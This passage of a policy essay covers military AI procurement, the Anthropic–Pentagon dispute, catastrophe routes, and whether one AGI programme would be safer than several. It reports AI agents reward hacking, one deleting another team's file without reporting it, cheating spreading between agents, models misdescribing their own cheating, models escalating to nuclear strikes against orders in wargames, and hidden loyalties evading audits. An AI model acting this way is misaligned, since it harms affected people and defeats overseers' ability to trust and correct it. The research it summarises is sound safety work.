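NSPM-11 also directs agencies to bring in several competing suppliers quickly. This provides a backup and makes an agency's threat to end a contract more believable, because an agency with three interchangeable models can do without one. When Claude was the only model on the classified networks, Anthropic had far more bargaining power than any single supplier has today.

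### Who should set the limits?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If each supplier set its own rules, what the military could do would depend on the opinions of a few executives and might change whenever a company was sold. A company that can prohibit surveillance could also prohibit helping an ally. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. Amodei himself agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) adds the practical objection that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty about whether an important system will work. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration, but commanders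 of any party would share that concern.

These arguments are strongest against a company that wants to approve individual operations or keep an off switch. They are weaker against a fixed limit the buyer knows about in advance, since the buyer can plan around it or choose another product. The limit on autonomous weapons was also partly a warning about what Claude could do reliably. Anthropic is well placed to judge that, but it has no similar expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

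Yet "all lawful uses" is also least reassuring for surveillance, because the executive branch's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, often in secret. The Pentagon can change its own policy on autonomous weapons. A contract term is one of the few limits that officials cannot rewrite without someone else's agreement. Anthropic could not make sure the government followed its terms, but the government had to ask Anthropic to remove them, which is how the public learned of the disagreement.

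The blacklisting has made it riskier for other companies to insist on such terms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company because they worried about being associated with it, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the September ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials support a rehearing.

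The blacklisting didn't scare companies away from military work, since eight signed up for the classified networks by May. It may have deterred them from asking for limits, but outsiders can't count the requests that companies decided not to make.

Elected governments decide military policy, which justifies the Pentagon in dropping Anthropic and buying from someone else, but not in trying to cut the company off from its other customers. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another. The Pentagon replied that ordinary purchasing rules might not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, a fair concern because Claude had reached classified networks through Palantir. Lin noted, however, that those rules appear to cover subcontractors too.

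Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. An elected body would then set the limit, as the Pentagon's defenders want, and the executive could not remove it by changing a policy or a supplier. Congress would still have to define "unlawful" more precisely than NSPM-11 does, or the executive's lawyers would keep deciding what the ban covers.

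## How could narrow control of military AI end in catastrophe?

The Pentagon can use an AI model without its maker knowing how, and overseers often lack the access or expertise to find out. This makes errors and abuses harder to correct, but most would fall far short of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never fully recover. No known failure of military AI has come close to either.

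Narrow control of military AI could contribute to catastrophe in three ways. A small group could use AI to seize power, a defect in one widely used model could cause failures in many military commands at once, or governments that can't see each other's programmes could misjudge one another and go to war. Each route is a chain of several steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole chain.

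| Route | What would have to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | AI can do work that now needs many people's cooperation | Good for office work and analysis, weak for the use of force |
| | A small group controls that AI | Brief and partial cases |
| | Nobody can stop or remove the group | Conjecture |
| Shared failure | Many commands depend on the same software | Strong |
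| | The software has a serious defect that testers missed | Strong for public models, unknown for military ones |
| | People act on the error before anyone notices | Some, from single strikes and exercises |
| | The damage reaches a catastrophic scale | Conjecture |
| Misjudgement | States cannot measure each other's military AI | Strong |
| | They assume the worst, or deploy systems too early | Mostly theory |
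| | A crisis then escalates out of control | Simulations |

### A seizure of power

The best-known version of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper starts from the fact that nobody can take over a country alone. A would-be ruler needs soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse, stall or warn others. If AI could do their work, the ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

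The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that all of them go along with it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it needs only five, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The 5% is invented, but any similar figure gives the same pattern.

One of the three risk factors that Davidson and his co-authors identify is AI that is loyal to a single leader. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but developers could build an AI system to obey whoever is in charge. Commanders have a good reason to want obedient software, because an unexpected refusal could ruin an operation, a worry the D.C. Circuit's majority expressed in the Anthropic case. A developer could in principle train a model to obey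 lawful orders and refuse to help with a coup. But someone would have to decide what the model treats as lawful, and that person might be the leader the model is supposed to restrain.

Another risk factor is hidden loyalty, where a model appears to serve the government but secretly favours one person or group. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors usually missed such loyalties in specially built test models when they could only question the models, though checks of the training data reliably found them. Nobody has publicly reported a model with a hidden loyalty in military use.

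The remaining factor is exclusive access, where only a small group can use AI capabilities that outsiders can neither match nor inspect. The group need not be in government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of their company's next system. It warns that companies could gain abilities normally associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without democratic checks.

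Access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview was only weakly exclusive, because rival companies and two governments also had it and Anthropic did not expect its lead to last. A plotter would need a longer lead and would have to limit access to far fewer people.

Today's armed forces also need far more than five people. Maven and GenAI.mil help staff work faster, but people still guard the bases, load the weapons and fly most of the aircraft. All of them could refuse to take part in a coup, and so could the analysts and planners who use the software.

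Research on past coups suggests that their refusals would affect one another, unlike in the arithmetic above. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could weaken civilian control of the military, draws on work by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who treats a coup as a coordination problem. A unit's decision to comply depends partly on what it expects other units to do. One public refusal can therefore encourage many more, but a leader who already appears to be in control may meet little resistance. AI could help a plotter even without replacing most soldiers, if it convinced them that resistance was pointless.

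Governments have long tried to prevent coups by dividing armed power among rival forces, and the same research finds that this makes seizing power harder. Dividing AI among suppliers might also help, but *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds the condition that no single coalition should be able to disable every means of recovery. Three models from three companies wouldn't meet that condition if they all ran on one platform under the same officials.

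A gradual takeover may be more likely than a sudden coup. The paper also cites research finding that modern democracies more often erode because elected leaders expand their own powers. Such a leader could replace reluctant officials with AI one office at a time, and no single replacement would look like a seizure of power. This seems more plausible than a coup in the near future because it needs less capable AI, and governments are already automating office work for ordinary reasons. The slower pace would also give courts, legislators and voters more time to object.

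A seizure of power could be existential in Grey and Segerie's sense without killing anyone, but it would have to be permanent. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers and officials stopped cooperating. If AI did their work, a ruler might survive without their cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the major challenges of rapid AI progress. But nobody has shown that AI could run a state without widespread human help, or hold off other states with comparable AI.

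### One defect in many commands

Many offices can fail together without anyone plotting it. An analyst who can't tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck misleads one office, but a model with the same weakness misleads every office that uses it. Every US combatant command now has Maven, so the conditions for this kind of failure already exist. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that when institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, their failures can become correlated.

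Suppose each model has a 10% chance of containing a serious undetected defect (another invented figure). If every command uses the same model, there is a 10% chance that they all have the defect. If the commands are split among three unrelated models, the chance that all three are defective is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is defective rises to about 27%. Using several models therefore makes it more likely that some commands have a defective model, but much less likely that all of them do.

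Cheating is one kind of defect that outsiders have measured. An agent cheats when it satisfies the check on its work without properly doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare 20 models on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

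The figures below for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the test. The others come from the tracker.

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
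| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The lowest and highest rates both belong to models from companies that the Pentagon approved for its classified networks in May. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can learn little about a particular version from who made it. Gray Swan did not test military versions, which may have different training, instructions and safety software, so its figures can't show how often the models in Maven cheat. Because rates vary so much between versions, a military would need to test each one it uses.

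A military agent told to compare proposed targets with a list of schools and hospitals might mark the check as complete without doing it. Even at a high rate, such cheating would become a shared failure only if something produced the same error in many places, such as a common trigger or agents copying one another. At a rate of 0.8%, a million tasks would produce about 8,000 bad results, but if these were scattered at random, other staff would have a chance to catch many of them.

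There is good evidence that AI agents copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

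None of this happened on a military network, and the agents could read each other's submissions, which a military could prevent. But sharing work is one of the main reasons to use many agents, and the Pentagon already uses many on GenAI.mil.

Comparing systems from rival suppliers and agencies can catch such errors. Maven's users have both ChatGPT and Grok, so they could give both the same question and investigate when the answers differ. The Defense Intelligence Agency's MARS is separate from Maven's data system and could expose mistakes in it. This works well when only one system has the defect.

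It works less well if the rivals share a weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute checked whether models broke the rules during tests of their hacking abilities. All five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of their 475 runs each. The institute treats these figures as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

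These two companies also have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test, so the results clearly depend heavily on the choice of task. When comparing different suppliers' models to catch cheating, how often both cheat on the same task matters more than how often each cheats. If two models each cheat on 10% of tasks, independently of each other, both will cheat on only about 1%. If they tend to cheat on the same tasks, that figure could be as high as 10%, and a comparison would catch almost nothing. Two sound models can also make the same mistake if both rely on wrong data from Maven.

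Most shared failures would still end in lost equipment, bad intelligence or the wrongful deaths of far fewer than 10% of humanity. The most likely exception is a false warning of nuclear attack. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe his decision as disobedience and ask whether military AI could allow for it.

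They also note that the Pentagon's 2022 plan to link its battlefield networks and use AI to help interpret the data includes nuclear command and control. This doesn't mean AI will decide on a launch, and the US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year promised to keep a human involved in such decisions. But a human in Petrov's position needs information that doesn't come from the faulty system. If one model had analysed the satellite images, checked the radar and written the summary, an officer might mistake a single repeated error for three independent confirmations. No public evidence shows that any country has built its warning system this way.

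### Misjudgement between states

A false alarm is more dangerous when each side already expects the worst of the other. Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is much harder to count and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead.

Military AI is also harder to inspect than missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how treaty inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has an instrument that can show whether an AI model would behave recklessly in a crisis, and even an inspector with full access to the model couldn't find out with current methods.

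*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a formal model of what rivalry might do to safety. State A's security depends on its own AI capability, m_A, and its rival's, m_B:

U_A = m_A − ψm_B

Here ψ is a positive number that measures how much A suffers from B's strength. The model assumes that safety work slows capability growth. If ψ is 1 and both states start at a strength of 10, A's score is 0. If A then pauses for testing while B advances to 12, A's score falls to −2. If both advance to 12 instead, A's score is 0, but both have less thoroughly tested systems. Each state therefore skimps on safety, though both would be better off if neither did.

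Secrecy is easy to add to the formula. If A knows only that B is between 8 and 14, and A plans for 14, it will act as though its score were −4. It may then skip the tests to catch up with a rival that is actually behind.

The pessimistic result depends heavily on the formula having no term for accidents, which means a state never suffers for deploying a bad system. A real army has its own reasons to test, because defective software can kill its own troops or miss the enemy. The model is best read as an explanation of how competition could reduce safety, since it doesn't show how often this happens.

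Specialists also dispute whether states are in an AI arms race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises an argument by Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, that AI is a general-purpose technology and that military spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending does in a real arms race. He sees an ordinary security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race but could include one in military applications.

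Even a true arms race may not lead to war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* explains that the connection depends on how hostile the states are, whether attack is easier than defence, and whether they are reacting to each other. Two armies that buy similar drones at the same time may just be replacing old equipment.

Crises are easier to study, at least in simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then simultaneously announced an intention and took an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear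 war.

Payne also included accidents. Occasionally the software replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them.

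All-out nuclear war was rare in the games, and Gemini chose it only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. In both games, the opponent saw the larger attack but did not know it was accidental.

Earlier studies found something similar. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five language models in a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues tended to escalate at first. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, some launched nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's orders not to, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

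These studies are better evidence about AI players than about hidden programmes. Payne's players cited figures for each side's nuclear strength, so they lacked information about their opponent's intentions rather than its arsenal. When an accident happened, the opponent never learned that it was accidental, so the games can't show how much openness would have helped. All three models are also now several releases old. Human leaders have been far more restrained, as no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

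Human restraint depends partly on having time to think. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of those without one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis running ten times faster and lasting 31 hours. They quote Robert F. Kennedy's view that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Military AI could shorten the time for decisions in this way if each side feared that the other's software would act first.

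*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same worry to a secret national project to build superintelligence. It cites a wargame in which countries losing such a race regularly turned to direct military conflict. It also argues that the project probably couldn't stay secret, since even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A partial leak could be especially dangerous, because a rival might learn enough to be alarmed without learning how far the project had got.

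Secrecy can also help governments avoid an attack or a wider war. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the argument that openness may reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. A state that admitted its air-defence software often failed might invite an attack. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington knew but kept quiet, partly because publicity would have increased the pressure to retaliate.

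But Washington could overlook the Soviet pilots because it knew who they were and could judge what Moscow wanted. Keeping the pilots secret from the public let both governments back down. If a strike by faulty software looks deliberate, secrecy between governments can leave them unable to do so. The state responsible could say the strike was an accident, but it may not understand why its model failed, and the other side would have little reason to believe the explanation.

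## Would one closely held programme be safer than several?

If rivalry makes developers and governments take risks, one remedy is to remove the rivals. Several writers have considered merging the leading American AI developers into one state-backed programme, with or without allied countries. They mostly mean a programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

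### The case for merging

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for a government project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to be a decisive weapon and thinks no chief executive should command it. He points out that democracies keep nuclear weapons in check through courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by letting many companies own arsenals. These checks have a much longer record than any AI company's board.

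He also worries about haste. A country with a lead over its rivals could use some of that lead to pause and fix safety problems, but separate companies would all have to agree to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster competitors. A single programme could have one set of danger thresholds, and no competitor could gain by ignoring them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's own safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

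The risk of theft is another reason to merge programmes. In 2024 no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by researchers at RAND, a think tank. Only the top two levels are meant to stop a determined state, and reaching them would involve intrusive vetting and work in windowless secure rooms. Companies are unlikely to impose these conditions on their staff unless competitors must do the same.

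Others want public control for different reasons. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two companies into national laboratories overseen by Congress if they fail financially. They want the resulting models to be open and transparent, so the programme would be public but not closely held. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

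### An allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares private companies, a national project, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. Belfield ranks the partnership first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements rather than measurements. Although he favours centralising, he thinks a purely national project would be more prone to misuse than private companies.

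The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and build a shared computing cluster, probably in the United States and guarded by its security agencies. They would start with a pilot model and decide whether to pay for each larger one. Licensed companies or public agencies in each member country could then adapt the finished model and sell access to it, much as one uranium enrichment plant can supply many power stations. Eventually the partnership might get first claim on all the most advanced chips, so other developers would have to join it or train smaller models.

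Washington would make the final decisions, but its allies could object or leave. Belfield thinks this would make it harder to plan a reckless training run or a surprise attack in secret. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had an account that officials hid from Congress and even the vice president. His preferred model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get some access, though he admits it is notorious for delays and overruns.

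Allies would have some bargaining power, because the United States depends on Dutch chipmaking equipment and Taiwanese factories. But in June 2026 Washington barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which suggests that it might stop sharing if it felt threatened. The proposal also assumes that training costs will keep rising steeply. Belfield accepts that cheaper training methods would weaken the case for pooling money.

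### What a merger would lose

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A rival developer has the expertise to notice that a competitor's model is unsafe or secretly loyal to someone, and a commercial reason to expose it. With no rivals, a programme could also keep its best models to itself, which would make a coup easier. Its leaders could promise outside checks and wide access, but nothing would force them to keep those promises once they had enough power.

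Classified work weakens this argument. OpenAI can test the public version of Grok, but it can't inspect what the Pentagon does with Grok on a secret network. Having several suppliers there creates a check only if the government lets them examine each other's systems, or examines the systems itself.

Merging programmes has mixed effects on security. It could leave fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but spies would try harder to get in. A very large programme might also have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones. Forethought sees no reason why the government couldn't secure several projects, though it admits it lacks expertise here. Insiders trying to seize control would also have only one programme to capture.

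China might respond to a US merger by merging its own developers and speeding up. Pooling American computers could increase the US lead, but bureaucracy could reduce it. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes several powers each accepting a serious risk of losing control as a global game of Russian roulette.

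Secrecy could also damage public trust. According to an article in Lawfare, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public support, partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons.

Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and its conclusion very uncertain. The conclusion also depends on the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend), which Forethought puts below 10%. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely would have more reason to accept concentrated power in return for less racing.

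### Does competition make developers reckless?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. A lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least this much:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly loss from waiting. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With three labs and Gan's values (r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5), the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% in total. With one lab, the second term disappears and the total is 0.25%, so the lab would delay for a far smaller gain in safety.

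In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If a common rule makes three separate labs slow down together, the chance falls to 6%. If only one of the three slows to that pace, the chance is still 57%.

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these percentages are not forecasts. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule gives 3.8%. The model also leaves out deliberate misuse and the reactions of foreign governments. Its more useful result is that labs can slow down without merging if the same rule binds them all.

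Other models differ on whether each extra competitor adds danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the danger comes from having at least two players, and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. But *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. The two papers make different assumptions about what competitors choose. Under either model, a single American programme would still be in a race if it had a single Chinese rival.

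### The arithmetic of accidents and misuse

More projects also mean more chances for something to go wrong, even if competition doesn't make anyone careless. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of a grave accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The table changes one assumption at a time. All its figures are illustrative, as are those in the examples that follow it.

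| Assumption | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents, 5% per project | 5% | 23% |
| A flaw common to all causes about half of each project's 5% | 5% | 14% |
| A flaw common to all causes the whole 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Competition raises the chance to 10% per project | 5% | 41% |
| Each project's leaders have a 3% chance of attempting grave misuse, and rivals stop 90% of attempts | 3% | 1.5% |
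| The same, but rivals stop only half | 3% | 7% |

Shared flaws make accidents happen together, which lowers the chance of having any accident but leaves the average number among the five projects at 0.25. This is safer if one accident is enough for catastrophe, but more dangerous if the world could survive one failure and not five at once. Similar technology can also make competition worse. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that developers are more likely to race to release AI too early when their technologies are more closely correlated.

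Five independent projects would each need a risk of about 1% to be as safe together as a single project with a 5% risk. But the number of projects can mislead, because the danger comes from what they do. A merged programme that carried out five training runs, each with an independent 5% risk, would have a total risk of about 23%, the same as five separate projects with a 5% risk each.

Extra projects add people who might attempt misuse and people who might stop it. When misuse is rare, five projects have a lower risk of misuse than one if rivals stop more than four in five attempts. For n projects, the threshold is 1 − 1/n. This assumes that no outside check could stop the leaders of a single programme.

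Counting accidents as well as misuse can reverse the answer. If rivals stop 90% of misuse and accidents are independent, the chance of either disaster is about 8% with one project and 24% with five. If all the accident risk comes from a shared flaw, the chance is still about 8% with one project but about 6% with five, which makes five slightly safer.

A foreign reaction could also cancel the benefit of merging. If five American projects and one Chinese project each had an independent 5% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 26%. If merging led to a race between two national programmes, each with a 15% risk, the chance would be 28%.

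### Designs in between

Developers could keep separate research teams but train their largest models in shared facilities under government guard. This would give them state-level protection against theft. They would still race each other, however, and whoever ran the facilities could favour one developer or shut out another.

Forethought suggests a narrower central programme that would only train and safety-test base models. It would have to share nearly up-to-date versions with several companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Alternatively, several developers could continue as they do now but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Another rule could limit the leading developer's advantage by requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

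Any of these designs would need inspectors with the power to block work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but describes possible internal checks on a centralised programme. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but extending the pause would require increasingly senior approval. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each major stage by a supermajority. One team would estimate the risks and a separate one would audit how the programme managed them, possibly under a special inspector general. Staff could dispute a decision anonymously through a representative.

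This is much stronger than the oversight of today's classified AI, but the people who run it could still be removed. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board on bodies whose members the president appoints, and Trump has already dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general. She acknowledges that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A board that took its job seriously might therefore have to stop the programme repeatedly, while military leaders warned that a rival was catching up.

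Developers might also slow down without a central programme. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and describes a strategy in which the leader races a certain distance beyond what safety research can support, then waits for that research or its rival to catch up. But each firm has to know roughly how advanced the other is. Gan, summarising a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, notes that hidden capabilities make this kind of pacing harder to sustain. Secret military versions could therefore undermine an agreement between the companies that make them.

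Competition law is another obstacle to cooperation between AI developers. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce the danger, but that developers may hold back for fear of antitrust action. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he says policymakers already have the tools to fix this.

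The current American approach lets each company decide how fast to develop AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls and outside auditors but does not limit how fast the companies develop new models.

### The facts that would settle it

Some of the missing facts can be measured. Testers could give different developers' models the same dangerous tasks and count how often they fail on the same ones, which would show how far the 23% overstates the risk from having several projects. Security agencies could stage break-ins at several protected developers and at one shared facility. If the separate developers resisted them as well as the shared facility did, the risk of theft would be a poor reason to merge the projects.

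It is harder to find out how much of the danger comes from haste. If developers know how to make their models safe but lack the time, removing competitors could help a great deal. If nobody knows how, a single programme would have to be willing to stop until someone worked it out. The best evidence that it would stop might come from a smaller pilot, if the pilot's board blocked an important training run and the government accepted the decision.

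Beijing's reaction to a merger may be impossible to learn in advance. A merger could also be difficult to undo, because a programme that had gained a large lead and close ties to the president might resist being broken up, whereas several projects can still merge later. This favours trying shared facilities and binding inspections first. Some supporters of centralising reply that it will happen anyway and that a programme designed early would be better than one put together in a crisis. Forethought agrees that early design would be better if a merger were inevitable, but doubts that it is, because the government can also work with several companies through contracts and partnerships.

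## How does one state's practice become a precedent for others?

Whether the United States merges its AI developers or keeps several suppliers working in secret, other governments might follow its example in several ways. A foreign ministry could argue that American conduct, together with that of other states, has made a practice lawful. A minister facing awkward questions could skip the legal argument and reply that the Americans do the same. Or an army could buy an American system and adopt American working methods because the software and the contract are based on them.

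People use "precedent" for legal positions, political examples and templates, which leave different evidence. Governments have to state a legal position for it to influence others, so a legal precedent leaves letters, speeches and court filings. A political example may leave only a remark in a parliamentary debate. A template can spread without any official deciding to copy or endorse another state's approach. An army that buys a targeting system also gets its approval screens and licence terms, as Poland may have done with the American system Maven.

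### When practice becomes law

Treaties bind the states that join them, while customary international law is unwritten and, with a few exceptions, binds every state. Under the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), written by its International Law Commission, a practice counts as custom only if states generally follow it and accept it as a matter of legal right or duty. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, and without it even a very common practice is not customary law.

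A general practice must be widespread, representative and reasonably consistent, but it doesn't have to be universal or old. One state can't create it alone, however powerful it is. The commission looks closely at the practice of states that an activity particularly affects, but says this has nothing to do with their power. For rules on foreign investment, it considers the practice of both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. By the same reasoning, a rule on AI-assisted strikes would have to take account of the practice of the countries that the strikes hit.

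Companies can't create custom either. Anthropic's limits on Claude would matter only if governments endorsed or reacted to them. A government's own contract could count, because the commission treats a state's commercial activities as state practice. But an "all lawful uses" clause doesn't show what a government thinks international law allows, so it is poor evidence of *opinio juris*.

A state's secret conduct contributes nothing to customary international law until other states know about it, though the public doesn't have to know. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn’t Always Golden* explains that custom develops through claims and counter-claims, and a government can't accept or reject something it has never heard of. An airstrike is hard to hide, so it can influence the law on airstrikes, but it adds nothing to the law on AI targeting if no other government knows that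 software proposed the target.

Partial secrecy is harder to assess. Allies may know about a programme in confidence, which satisfies the commission's rule, but the practice of a few close allies is hardly general. *Publicity in International Lawmaking* argues for a stricter rule, under which states must publicly acknowledge what they did. A leaked programme that officials refuse to confirm would not count as state practice under that rule. Under the commission's rule, a leak could matter a good deal, because once governments know about conduct that harms them, their failure to protest may suggest that they accept it as lawful.

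### Why states adopt the same policy

Secrecy weakens legal precedents, but governments can still copy what they learn about each other. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which opens a symposium on the spread of liberal policies, identifies four ways in which some countries' choices influence later choices by others.

One state's practice can spread to others through coercion, competition, learning or imitation. Coercion is pressure from a powerful state, which might share its technology only with governments that adopt its secrecy rules. In competition, a government adopts a practice because a rival's use of it has put the government at a disadvantage. Learning means looking at the results elsewhere and concluding that the practice works. Imitation, also called emulation, means following countries that a government admires or resembles, without much evidence about results.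 It can be hard to tell imitation from learning until the leading state's policy fails, when a government that was learning should reconsider but an imitator may carry on.

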